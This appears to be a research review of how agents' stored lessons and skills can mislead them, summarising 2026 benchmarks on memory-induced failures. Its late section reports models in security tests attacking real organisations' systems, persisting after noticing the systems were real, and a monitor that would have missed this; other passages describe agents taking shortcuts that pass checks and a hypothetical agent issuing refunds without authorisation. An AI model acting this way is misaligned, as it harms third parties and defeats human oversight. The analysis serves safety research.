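Testing lessons and limiting their reuse takes effort, and sometimes keeps an agent from using a lesson that would have helped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often misapplied lessons do harm and how serious the harm is. In experiments from 2026, stored lessons seldom turned a success into a failure, perhaps in a few runs out of a hundred. But the usual way of reporting results can hide these cases, and some habits that agents learn from experience make them harder to prevent.

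### Harm compared with what

An agent can use a lesson and fail for some other reason. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to buy a coffee grinder small enough for a particular countertop. With its full library of skills, the agent overlooked the size limit. When the researchers hid two irrelevant skills, one of them about checking what Spotify was playing, it bought a suitable grinder. But the agent had also failed with no skills at all, so the full library did not turn a success into a failure.

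Whether a lesson did harm should be judged by comparing the same agent on the same task with and without memory. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) attributes a failure to a skill only if the agent can solve the task, or solve it more efficiently, without that skill. Comparing different tasks can mislead. If an agent consults its notes mainly on hard tasks, it will succeed less often on the tasks where it used them, even if the notes always help.

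A run can also show signs of copying but fail for another reason. In Yao and colleagues' robot experiments, 41 of 93 failed runs made heavy use of positions stored in the notes. But on one task, tightening a nut, the 14 successful runs relied on stored positions as much as the six failures did.

Even a fair comparison can hide harm if it reports only the average. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, therefore measure two things. Rescue is how often the agent fails without memory and succeeds with it, and harm is how often the reverse happens. They are related by

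rescue − harm = success rate with memory − success rate without memory

If a memory system helps an agent pass ten tasks it would have failed, but makes it fail ten it would have passed, the agent's average score is the same as with a system that does nothing. Someone who saw only the average would have no reason to look for the ten new failures.

### Rescues and harms in real repositories

Each test task in MemDev-Bench is a real bug fix or feature from an open-source project, paired with earlier tasks from the same project. Chen and colleagues removed earlier tasks that gave away the answer. A language model then graded the others as strongly related, weakly related or unrelated to the test task, and three software engineers checked the grades. The full benchmark has 555 test tasks and 4,869 earlier ones, and the experiments used the 344 test tasks from Python projects.

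The agent, Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through the earlier tasks in order while a memory system stored what it learned. The researchers then froze the memory and ran the test task three times. They also had to stop the agent from looking up the published fixes. Without any memory, it solved 93% of the tasks with open web access and 73% when they blocked such searches.

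The study used 133 hard tasks, which the agent had failed in at least two of three preliminary runs without memory, and 50 easy ones, which it had solved in at least two. Each task came with three versions of the project's history: only related tasks, both related and unrelated tasks, and a longer history of up to 35 tasks. The table shows results averaged across five memory systems.

| Test tasks | History | Rescue | Harm | Success with memory | Success without memory |
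|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Related only | 11.7% | 7.1% | 39.9% | 35.3% |
| Hard | Unrelated added | 11.5% | 8.0% | 38.8% | 35.3% |
| Hard | Longer history | 11.7% | 7.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| Easy | Related only | 3.4% | 2.5% | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Easy | Unrelated added | 3.2% | 3.7% | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| Easy | Longer history | 2.6% | 3.2% | 93.3% | 94.0% |

On the hard tasks, rescue ranged from 9.9% to 13.2% and harm from 4.8% to 9.9%, depending on the system and the history. The best combination of system and history raised success to 42.6%. With the longer history, one system, MemOS, had rescue and harm rates of 9.9% each, so its success rate was the same as with no memory.

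On the easy tasks, harm was more common than rescue once the history included unrelated work. Success dropped by less than one point as a result, less than the usual variation between runs without memory. Adding unrelated history to the related tasks barely changed the rescue rate for either group, so the agent could still find useful notes among the irrelevant ones.

Much of the measured harm could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues compare each of the three runs with memory to each of the three runs without it. If an agent solves a task half the time regardless of what its notes contain, a quarter of these pairs will count as rescues and a quarter as harms.

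In their figures, between 30 and 36 of the hard tasks had mixed results across the three runs without memory. Comparing those runs with one another in the same way gives a rough "harm" rate of 7.5% to 9%, although none of them had any memory. The harm rates in the table are no higher than this, so they can't show how often memory breaks a hard task. The net gain of about four points is better evidence of memory's overall effect, because chance adds equally to rescue and harm on average.

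Most memory systems seem to help a little. Chen and colleagues tested 29 others, running each once on 150 of the tasks with only related history. Success rates ranged from 46.0% to 52.7%, and seven systems scored below the 47.8% achieved without memory.

### Four ways a sound lesson goes wrong

Chen and colleagues looked for failures caused by memory on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. They read the failed runs with memory and attributed a failure to memory only if it had visibly shaped the decision or edit that failed. They found 115 such cases, about 3.4% of the 3,420 runs (76 tasks, each run three times with each of five memory systems and three histories). Reading the runs can miss influence that leaves no trace, but it measures the harm from memory better than counting every failure.

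They sorted these cases into four overlapping types, all of which one of their sample histories can illustrate. While adding an option to xarray, a library for labelled data, an agent changed how some existing functions worked. A test then failed because metadata, such as the units of a measurement, had disappeared. The agent learned that these functions should keep metadata unless the user asks them not to. The table gives invented examples of how this lesson could go wrong on a later task.

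| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The lesson assumes something that is no longer true. | The project has decided to drop metadata by default. The agent treats this as a bug and restores the old behaviour. |
| The agent applies the right fix in the wrong place. | Metadata disappears when xarray saves a file. The agent changes the code that reads files instead. |
| The agent does more than the task needs. | A user wants the option added to one function. The agent also changes the default in a dozen others. |
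| The agent fails to revise. | The agent applies the remembered fix and the test still fails. It keeps adjusting that fix and never looks for another cause. |

Fixes in the wrong place were the most common type of error with every history, especially when the history mixed related and unrelated work. They often occurred after the agent had found the right file, so better search alone would not have prevented them. Failure to revise was the rarest type and occurred most often with the longer history.

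Incompatible assumptions were most frequent when all the history was related. Restricting an agent to relevant lessons therefore doesn't remove this risk and may increase it. A lesson about the same functions is more likely both to look applicable and to contain assumptions about how those functions behave.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a real example of an incompatible assumption. In one puzzle game, the action that brings two markers together on level 4 has the reverse effect on level 5, and the effect reverses again on level 6. In all three runs, Anthropic's Opus 5 carried the level 4 direction into level 5. The record of level 4 could not have exposed the mistake, because the belief was true there. In two of the runs, the model then rewrote its program so that the direction had to be supplied each time, and on level 6 it found the right one within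 a few actions. In the third run, it only corrected the stored value, so it was wrong again on level 6.

A false assumption can also enter when the agent writes the lesson down. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes observations that were saved to memory without their conditions, or with more certainty than the evidence allowed. Yao and colleagues' robot notes include a lesson of this kind. In four of seven successful practice runs at putting a pen in a holder, the success signal came during a late adjustment, when the pen already seemed to be in place. The notes included a caveat that this didn't prove what had caused the success, but they still recommended such adjustments. With these notes, the robot succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests.

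Misapplying a lesson can be much worse than wasting an attempt. *STRATA* (2026) describes a family of tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, that an agent could solve without memory. With a memory system called Hermes, the agent retrieved a detailed procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it exactly. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. *STRATA* concludes that because an agent can carry out detailed procedures directly, they transfer well but are also dangerous.

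### When experience replaces checking

An agent could catch many of these mistakes by inspecting the new context before it acts or checking the result afterwards. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, a paper by researchers at Apple, found that agents with stored experience often skipped both steps.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, attempted a series of tasks in each of four environments, with complete records of its earlier attempts in the prompt. With the best rule for choosing which records to keep, its average success rate rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. The agent also spent less time searching code and reading documentation, which is usually justified because a repository's layout or an app's commands rarely change between tasks.

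But the agent also cut back on checks that were specific to the task. In one environment, it had to repair faulty database queries and could test a query before submitting it. As its experience grew, it increasingly submitted repairs without testing them. On the last task of one series, it skipped the test in all 16 attempts, whereas without stored experience it ran a query first in every attempt. All the attempts failed in both cases because the grader expected the rows in an order that the task did not specify, so this example can't show how much harm skipping the test does.

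A task in AppWorld shows a possible harm. The agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally between four people. In one attempt, it found the bill and the three roommates, requested $31.25 from each and finished. The correct amount was $29.75, and $31.25 would be correct for a $125 bill. The agent did not read the requests back, and only 1 of its 16 attempts included such a final check.

Even so, experience helped on this task overall. The agent succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with its records, compared with 6 without them. When the researchers also updated the model's weights, with training that reinforces higher-scoring attempts, all 16 attempts succeeded, and 7 of them included a final check. Across the environments, agents trained this way kept most of the time savings and resumed many of the checks. The researchers caution that they have not shown that the checks caused the improvement.

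Skipping checks matters because a check is often the only way to discover that a lesson doesn't fit. Suppose a lesson fits nine tasks out of ten, and a quick check would reveal four out of five misfits. An agent that always checks will misapply the lesson in 2% of tasks, compared with 10% for one that never checks. But in most tasks the check finds nothing wrong, so an agent that learns from its successes may come to treat it as wasted effort.

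Skipping a check also leaves the agent with less evidence to learn from. If the agent in repository B clears the cache without first running the tests in a fresh copy, and the next run fails, the record won't show whether the cache had been stale. The agent then has little basis for adding the right condition to its lesson.

Out-of-date experience can do more harm as it accumulates. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tasks where what they had learned earlier was out of date. They succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task of the same kind, 33% after three and 26% after ten. When the experience was still valid, they succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. The more often agents had used a tool, the more they relied on what they knew about it. Out-of-date experience did harm whether it was in the conversation, a file of notes, retrieved memories or a reusable script.

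Chen and colleagues also gave their agent complete records instead of notes. The agent took about a third fewer steps than without memory, partly because it searched and read less. On the easy tasks, the harm rate was 0.7% when all the records were related and 4.2% when some were unrelated, but with only 50 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

When the Apple researchers moved memories between environments, the memories helped on SWE-bench and hurt on AppWorld. This may be because the agent already solved 58% of AppWorld tasks without memory, compared with 13% on SWE-bench, so there were more successes that memories could turn into failures. The researchers tested only one task order, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

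### Skills whose effects cancel out

Averages can hide the harm done by a single skill as well as the harm done by a whole memory store. In Cheng and colleagues' program-repair tests, for example, a skill that helped with one family of tasks lowered scores in others. To measure such effects, Wang and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment on an agent's skill library. In each of 12 trials, they included each skill with a probability of 40% and ran the agent on the same 15 tasks. The effect of skill *j* on task *i* is then

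C(j, i) = success rate on task i in trials with skill j − success rate on task i in trials without it

Two skills for GPT-5.1 on AppWorld show how opposite effects can cancel out. The first is to make sure that each name in a note matches exactly one contact before requesting money. The second is to check the response each time the agent repeats an action that changes something.

| Skill | Average effect | Where it helped most | Where it hurt most |
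|---|---|---|---|
| Match names to contacts | −0.03 | +0.50, shared expenses | −0.67, tasks within one app |
| Check each response | +0.05 | +0.71, tasks with many changes | −0.23, tasks that only read data |

A developer who looked only at the averages would conclude that neither skill matters much. Both are sensible habits, but they take time, and the agent has a limited number of steps for each task.

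Each of these individual estimates compares about five runs with a skill to about seven without it, so the typical error can be as large as 0.29. Wang and colleagues report that for over 90% of the skills, the effect varied by more than 0.40 between tasks, but with only 15 tasks and errors of this size, chance alone could produce that much variation. They could not confirm the individual effects with statistical tests.

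Wang and colleagues got better evidence by acting on the estimates. For each new task, they predicted every skill's effect from its measured effects on the eight most similar test tasks, and hid the skills they expected to do harm. This raised GPT-5.1's success rate on AppWorld's standard tasks by 7.5 points, whereas rewriting and pruning the library for all tasks had added only 2.0. When they instead hid the skills with the best predicted effects, the success rate fell by 4.7 points, so the gain came from hiding the right skills rather than from shortening the prompt.

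Reusing lessons without checking whether they suit the task can lower an agent's success rate. On AppWorld's harder tasks, an automatically written library lowered GPT-5.1's success rate from 52.5% to 49.9%, though the same approach had raised it from 61.9% to 67.3% on the standard tasks. Wang and colleagues' full method, which hides some skills and adds five general procedures written by hand, reached 66.4% on the harder tasks. It usually hid only five or six of about 100 skills, so a library can do harm even when most of its skills are harmless on a given task.

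### New settings, shortcuts and combinations

Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolBench*, measured how well skills work beyond the tasks that produced them. They wrote 180 tasks in 30 families, covering work such as fixing code, processing data and arranging meetings. In each family, an agent learns from three tasks and writes or revises a skill. The researchers then freeze its skills and give it three harder tasks:

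- a change of context, where a broader request hides the need for the skill;
- a tempting shortcut, such as typing in an expected answer, which passes simple checks but fails hidden ones;
- a combination, where the agent has to use the skill together with others.

The table averages the results of ten models that wrote skills from their own experience and revised them after failures.

| Tasks | No skills | Skills from experience |
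|---|---|---|
| Learning tasks, repeated | 40.1% | 44.1% |
| Change of context | 38.3% | 37.0% |
| Tempting shortcut | 43.7% | 38.3% |
| Combination | 22.0% | 21.0% |

The skills helped when the agents repeated the tasks they had learned from, but on average they did not help with any of the new kinds of task. Performance fell most clearly on tasks with shortcuts, where six models got worse, one improved and three stayed the same. A skill that describes how to get a result may lead an agent to stop once it has something that looks like that result. Each model had only 30 tasks of each kind, so the results for individual models are uncertain, and the small average losses on the other two kinds could easily be due to chance.

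Testing skills only on familiar tasks can lead someone to keep skills that do harm on other tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's skills raised the success rate on the learning tasks from 38.9% to 48.9%, but lowered it on the three new kinds of task combined from 37.8% to 32.2%.

Skills that people wrote in advance did no better when the agents could not revise them. They lowered success on the new tasks for seven of the ten models. Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in these skills, so this is evidence about incomplete guidance, not about expert guidance in general.

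Agents did better with memory than without it when the memory held condensed records of their earlier attempts, with no skills drawn from them. Agents with these records succeeded on 37.6% of the new tasks on average, compared with 34.7% for agents with no memory and 32.1% for those with skills from experience. Lei and colleagues suggest that when agents turn records into skills, they discard details that would have helped them later. These could include the condition that made a procedure work.

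### The case that harm is rare

The strongest evidence against widespread harm comes from *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026), which tracked individual memories through 8,000 runs of a coding agent, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and three memory systems. The agent solved 73.0% of the tasks without memory and between 72.7% and 73.4% with it.

A second language model then read the records to judge what the agent had done with each memory. Most memories were irrelevant to the task, and the agent ignored at least half of the relevant ones. It acted on 714. Of these, 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference and the effect of the other 213 was unclear. The final results alone would not have revealed some of these effects, because the agent still succeeded in 5 of the 16 runs with a harmful memory and failed in 23.2% of the runs with a helpful one.

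These numbers may make memory look somewhat better than it is. The judge recorded harm only if it could trace a bad consequence to the memory, and one system's memories overlapped with discussions and fixes of the bugs in the test. Memory also raised the cost of a run by 9% to 293%, and that extra cost is wasted if the agent ignores the memories it receives.

Harmful memories affected 0.2% of Xu and colleagues' runs, compared with the 3.4% that Chen and colleagues found. The studies used different models and tasks, but how often the agents used their memories may explain part of the gap. Chen and colleagues chose histories that contained useful lessons, whereas Xu and colleagues' agent rarely received anything worth using. When Xu and colleagues' agent did act on a memory, it did harm about 2% of the time. As memory systems get better at supplying relevant lessons, agents will probably use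 those lessons more often, so harm could become more common even if the lessons are no worse.

Both studies count failed tasks, so they treat every failure as equally bad. Outside a benchmark, how much caution is justified depends on how much damage a mistake would do. If a lesson does harm in 2% of its uses, a check that always catches the problem is worth making when it takes less than 2% of the time the mistake would waste. For a rebuild that wastes one minute, that limit is about a second, so the agent might as well go ahead without checking. If clearing a shared cache would set a team back an eight-hour day, the limit is nearly ten minutes, which is ample time to find out who else uses the cache.

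## Whether agents can tell that a lesson does not fit

Checking who else uses a cache protects a team's work only if the agent then leaves the shared cache alone. Similarly, a lesson's written conditions and source labels help only if the agent compares them with its surroundings and acts on the result.

In experiments from 2026, agents mostly ignored memories unrelated to the task but often followed ones that were plausible but wrong. Some followed a memory even after acknowledging the evidence against it. Two theorems help explain what an agent would need in order to do better.

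### Knowing how the environment works

An agent's regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible one. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The changes are interventions on single variables, such as fixing a variable's value, and random mixtures of these. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model that an observer could reconstruct from the agent's choices.

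The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an observer knows the effect of clearing the cache in repository A when it is stale (+0.8) and when it isn't (−0.2), but not how often it is stale. The observer replaces a random share of A's failures with failures that stale caches didn't cause, and tells the agent how large the share is. The agent, which always chooses best, stops clearing the cache once the observer has replaced three quarters of the failures. Clearing the cache stops being worthwhile when stale caches cause 20% of failures. Only a quarter of the original failures remain at that point, so the observer can infer that stale caches caused 80% of the original failures. With enough such experiments, an observer can recover the causal graph of everything that affects the outcome, in almost all tasks the theorem covers.

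None of this shows that any given agent has such a model. The theorem assumes an agent that copes with all these changes to every variable, and an agent that copes with fewer may know only part of the causal structure. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the outcome by changing the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to others. It implies that an agent without a good causal model will do badly under some change, but it doesn't show which change that will be.

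The theorem also doesn't cover how an agent notices a change, because Richens and Everitt assume the agent knows what has changed. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor already knows that the patients have had it, but needs to know how it affects diseases and symptoms. An agent could understand build caches perfectly and still do harm in repository B because it had no sign that B was different. And even if an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, the agent might not use that model when it reads a stored lesson.

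### Knowing which environment it is in

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. The paper shows that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that is near-optimal in both must store something in memory that distinguishes them.

The theorem has two main conditions. Any near-optimal agent must reach the shared point with at least some minimum probability, ρ. And no action may be good in both environments, so that a wrong choice always costs at least some amount, g. If the agent's result is never more than ε below the best, then

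distance between its memories in the two environments ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ργᵗg)

The distance is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The step t at which the agent reaches the shared point can differ between the environments, and the discount factor γ gives later results less weight.

An agent that often chose wrongly at the shared point would lose more than ε, so in each environment it must choose well on at least a fraction 1 − η of its visits there. No action is good in both environments, and the agent's choice depends only on its memory and its goal, so its memories in the two environments must differ.

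Suppose an agent always meets a failed test run, discounting is negligible, and a wrong choice lowers the chance of a pass by at least 0.10, as it does in B. If the agent stays within 0.02 of the best result in both repositories, each η is 0.2 and the distance is at least 0.6. If the agent is allowed to fall 0.05 short, the bound drops to zero and the theorem no longer requires any difference.

Suppose a memory store keeps the rule "after a failed run, clear the cache" but not the fact that it came from repository A. If the agent sees the same error and the same notes in A and B, it has to clear the cache equally often in both. It loses 0.60 each time it doesn't clear the cache in A, and 0.10 each time it does in B. The best compromise is to clear the cache six times out of seven, which still loses about 0.09 on average in each repository.

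Real agents can usually see a repository's name and files, so their situation is seldom this bad. But if the memory store hasn't kept a record of where a lesson came from, the agent can't compare that place with the current one. Recording the source makes the comparison possible, but it doesn't show whether a difference matters. The agent only needs to remember differences that change the best action. If some action works well in both places, as running the tests in a fresh copy first may, the agent doesn't need to remember any.

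An agent that has just arrived in a new context may have nothing to remember that would show whether a lesson fits. Yamin and colleagues trained small agents in a grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is up or down, but in half of the worlds the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. An agent without memory reached its goal in 19% of tests, although choosing a direction at random would give 50%. An agent that remembered its last three steps reached it in 88%.

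The researchers then tried to identify the world from each agent's internal state. When agents first reached the fork, this worked 48% of the time, no better than guessing. After agents with memory had tried one direction and come back, it worked 97% to 100% of the time. The agents had to try a direction to learn which world they were in, and an agent in B may likewise have to run a test before it can tell B from A.

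### Four steps from a difference to a decision

Suppose B's cache is shared. Before that fact can protect the team, four things have to happen, and each can fail separately.

| Step | In repository B | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is visible. | A settings file shows that the cache is on a team server. | The agent never opens the file. |
| The agent notices it. | The agent recognises that the cache is shared. | It reads the file for another reason and overlooks the line. |
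| The agent links it to the lesson. | It realises that the lesson assumed a private cache. | It treats the two facts as unrelated. |
| The agent changes what it does. | It leaves the cache alone. | It mentions the risk and clears the cache anyway. |

Better search can help with the first step but not the last, and telling an agent to be careful can't give it a fact that nobody recorded.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants for memory-induced sycophancy, in which an assistant goes along with a user's remembered beliefs or preferences when it should rely on something else. Each test is a conversation of about ten turns followed by a question. These memories are not lessons from past tasks, but the assistant still has to decide whether stored text applies.

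In some test questions, a remembered preference conflicts with evidence from the same conversation. The small model Qwen3-8B answered these questions using several memory systems. LightMem retrieved only the preference 89% of the time, and the model got all of those questions wrong. This is a failure of the first step, because the model never received the evidence. With Mem0, the model answered 6% of questions correctly when it received only the preference, 36% when it received both, and 70% when it received only the evidence, though the last figure is based on about ten questions.

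More often, the model had the information and misused it. With three of the memory systems, 61% to 62% of all errors came after the software had retrieved the relevant memory. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed to notice the evidence, failed to link it to the memory or failed to act on it.

Models did better when new circumstances changed the scope of a preference than when evidence conflicted with it. In one example of changed circumstances, a user who normally wants the cheapest travel is planning a trip with tired parents and has to consider someone's knee pain. With the whole conversation in the prompt, Qwen3-8B answered 70% of such questions correctly, but under 1% of those where evidence conflicted with a preference. This may be because changed circumstances are easier to connect with a preference than facts are.

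In one case, the assistant clearly failed at the last step. A user generally preferred the model Atlas because it was familiar and quick to set up. For summarising finance reports, the evidence favoured another model, Boreal, which preserved figures better and needed fewer corrections. The assistant acknowledged Boreal's advantage with numbers but still recommended Atlas. Xiang and colleagues describe this case as typical but don't report how often such failures happen.

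### Following a wrong memory through a task

A wrong memory can do more damage in a task with many steps. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave agents short pieces of advice while they worked on websites. Some advice was helpful, and some was plausible but wrong, pointing to real buttons that led to the wrong result. As a control, they also gave agents advice meant for a different task on the same site. The table shows success rates on 231 tasks built for the study, with the advice in view at every step.

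| Model | No memory | Helpful advice | Wrong advice | Advice for another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 36.3% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 42.0% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | 53.2% | 1.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9% | 62.3% | 6.9% | 31.2% |

Advice for another task made little difference, so the agents could largely disregard a memory that plainly didn't apply. But advice that was plausible but wrong made them fail nearly every task they could otherwise complete. Each task was designed around a tempting mistake, so ordinary memory stores should do much less harm.

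In one group of tasks, the page displayed an explicit correction and the memory contained an instruction to ignore it. Three of the four models failed all of these tasks, though they had succeeded in 4% to 25% of them without the memory. Few real lessons include such an instruction, but a confidently worded lesson might have a similar effect.

Agents also seldom recovered from wrong advice. Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without advice on the WebArena benchmark. When helpful advice led an agent off the path it would otherwise have taken, the agent returned to that path 27% to 42% of the time. After wrong advice, it returned only 7% to 15% of the time. The coding agents similarly kept adjusting a remembered fix instead of looking for another cause.

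### Whether stronger models do better

On WebArena, five models took the first step that a wrong memory recommended in 63% to 72% of runs, and the stronger models were no less likely to do so. Chen and colleagues stress that stronger models lose more because their success rates fall from a higher starting point to a similar low level. In the tasks that Chen and colleagues built, however, Gemini-3-Flash lost the most percentage points only because it started with the highest success rate. It lost 79% of its successes, while the weaker models lost 88% to 94%.

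Newer models did better in some of Xiang and colleagues' tests. With the whole conversation in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered 60% of the questions where a preference conflicted with evidence and 78% of the questions about a changed preference. Four older or smaller models scored between 1% and 29% on the first kind and between 24% and 36% on the second. Answering a question is easier than carrying out a long task, so these results don't show that newer models would recover from a wrong first step. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

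### Warnings and silence

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to check whether a lesson fits. *MemGuard* (2026) prompts the agent to confirm that each memory's condition holds before using it, and to disregard any memory that current observations contradict. The prompt also lists warnings from past failures separately from recommended strategies.

Such instructions can also make an agent rely less on good memories. When Chen and colleagues added a warning to verify before acting, Qwen3.5-27B recovered 17.2 of the 21.2 points it had lost to wrong memories, but it also lost 11.0 of the 30.7 points it had gained from helpful ones. At these rates, the warning is worthwhile only if more than about 39% of the memories are wrong.

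Xiang and colleagues found the same trade-off with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the model had the whole conversation, a reminder not to let preferences override evidence raised accuracy by 31.6 points on questions where the two conflicted. The reminder lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on requests where the model should have used a preference. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer was worse. It gave the model no new evidence and lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points.

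Another approach is to keep doubtful memories out of the prompt. *Learning When to Remember* (2026) argues that coding agents need a separate measure of error for this decision. People can see and reject a wrong answer, but a wrong memory in the prompt can influence every later step unseen. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a separate memory agent decides when to give advice and when to stay silent. This approach had the best average results across several kinds of task, while showing the whole memory at every step gave less consistent results.

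The software still needs a way to identify doubtful memories, and similarity isn't enough. On 684 WebArena tasks, Chen and colleagues limited the agent to memories with higher relevance scores. For Qwen3.5-27B, this turned a 1.7-point gain over using no memory into a 1.7-point loss, and for Qwen3.5-9B it made a small loss slightly larger. Leaving the choice to the agent isn't safe either, since *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* cites a benchmark in which agents often failed to select the right skill by themselves.

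### Failure as evidence

An agent can learn from a failure that it needs a memory and which one might help. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B attempt each WebArena task without memory and retry with helpful advice only if it failed. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks, compared with 41.6% when it had the advice from the start and 40.3% with no memory. On tasks the researchers had built themselves, a second attempt without advice added only two or three points, so the gain on those tasks came mainly from the advice. To retry this way, an agent needs a reliable signal that it has failed, and its first attempt must not do lasting damage. The test used only helpful advice, so it doesn't show how the agent would treat a wrong memory on its second attempt.

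*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents improve at controlling a simulated robot. After each attempt, the agent received a score and a reason for any failure, then revised its code, tools and notes. The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on six tasks over six rounds, changing the layout of objects every round. In the last three rounds, the agent succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts with its full history and 3 of 36 with none. It succeeded in 12 of 36 when the researchers withheld only earlier images. When they withheld only the grader's feedback, it succeeded in 5 of 36, so notes and code were of little use without information about what had gone wrong.

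Li and colleagues also read the records of agents that reused experience from other tasks. They concluded that similarity helps an agent find experience that might apply, while evidence from failures helps it decide whether to reuse, adapt or discard that experience. For example, when Claude Opus 5.5 had to organise a table, it took a tool from a packing task that moved objects, and a note from a tool-storage task that tilting the gripper by 30 degrees extended its reach. The note described the problem that the tilt solved, so the agent could connect it with a failure to reach something.

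In three cases, an agent succeeded earlier when it started with experience from other tasks, in round 1 instead of 9, round 7 instead of 14, and round 8 instead of 15. This is weak evidence, because all three tasks had taken at least six rounds the first time, without that experience, and a second run might well have been faster anyway. The conclusion about failure evidence also comes from reading the records, not from an experiment that varied similarity and failure evidence separately.

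For the cache lesson, the agent would store the signs that the remedy has failed along with the remedy. If the tests still fail after the agent clears the cache, that is evidence against a stale cache, and the agent should drop the lesson and look for another cause. If the cache is shared, this evidence comes too late because the agent has already cleared the cache for its other users.

### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

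Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case and published a detailed assessment of the first three. In the tests, a model had to find a secret on a fictional target's computers. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

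The faulty premise in these incidents came from the prompt rather than a stored lesson. But the models had to make a similar judgement, because the evidence later contradicted the description they had been given of their situation. An agent may give up a note from memory more readily than a statement from the people running a test, so the incidents don't show how often stored lessons would cause the same problem.

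Claude Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. When Anthropic showed each result from the run separately to new instances of the model, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, the model clearly described its surroundings as real for only 1% of its actions, described them as simulated for 72%, and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

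The model's judgement also changed as it worked. Anthropic paused copies of the run at different points and asked the model whether its actions could affect real systems. It acknowledged that they could in up to 88% of answers soon after it had committed to a harmful plan, but in almost none by the time it carried out the plan.

Even when the model noticed the evidence, it often didn't change what it did. Anthropic replayed the point just before the model committed to the plan, with added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test in about 45% of them. The model stopped pursuing the plan by the original route in every replay only when there was an explicit statement that a system was on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way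 to do the same thing.

The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder of which systems were in scope came just before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. This is a reason to show an agent a lesson's conditions just before it acts, as well as at the start of the task.

The other models went wrong at different steps. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real but misread much of the evidence and concluded that it was in a replica. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

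In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show whether they would recognise a real system.

In July, Anthropic concluded from the models' reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on what they said. One of its automated monitors also relied too much on Mythos 5's reasoning. It accepted that the environment was simulated and would have missed the incident.

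An overseer who asks a working agent whether a lesson fits could be misled in the same way. Given the difference between 79% and 1%, it may be better to ask a new instance that hasn't started the task. In repository B, the new instance would receive the lesson and the settings file, and the software would block any attempt to clear the cache until the new instance had answered.

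## Lessons about permission and conduct

Tests of stored lessons mostly measure whether the agent completed its task. This suits lessons about technique, such as how to repair a failed test run. But some lessons record what a person allowed or what earned a good rating. Success in a test is poor evidence that these lessons are safe to reuse, because an agent can complete a task in a way nobody permitted.

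### A refund without a manager's approval

Suppose an agent processes refunds for the staff of a shop. Ana runs the online store and can authorise refunds herself. Whenever the agent asks whether to go ahead without a manager's approval, she clicks yes, so it stores the lesson that it should issue refunds without waiting for a manager. Later the agent works for Ben, who serves customers in the shop and needs a manager's approval for every refund. The lesson closely matches his request, so the agent pays the customer without that approval.

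A test of task success would not catch this mistake, because the payment goes through, the customer is satisfied, and skipping the approval saves time. A gate that ran the agent with and without the lesson would record a gain, and the lesson would count as beneficial under Cheng and colleagues' inequality for judging gates.

Trying the refund in a copy of the shop's system wouldn't show whether Ben may issue refunds either, because that depends on who gave him the authority and what it covers. Successful payments aren't evidence of that authority, however many there are. A fresh copy of a repository can show whether clearing the cache works, because that depends on how the software behaves. A tester could score the agent on authorisation as well as payment, but would need the shop's rules to do so.

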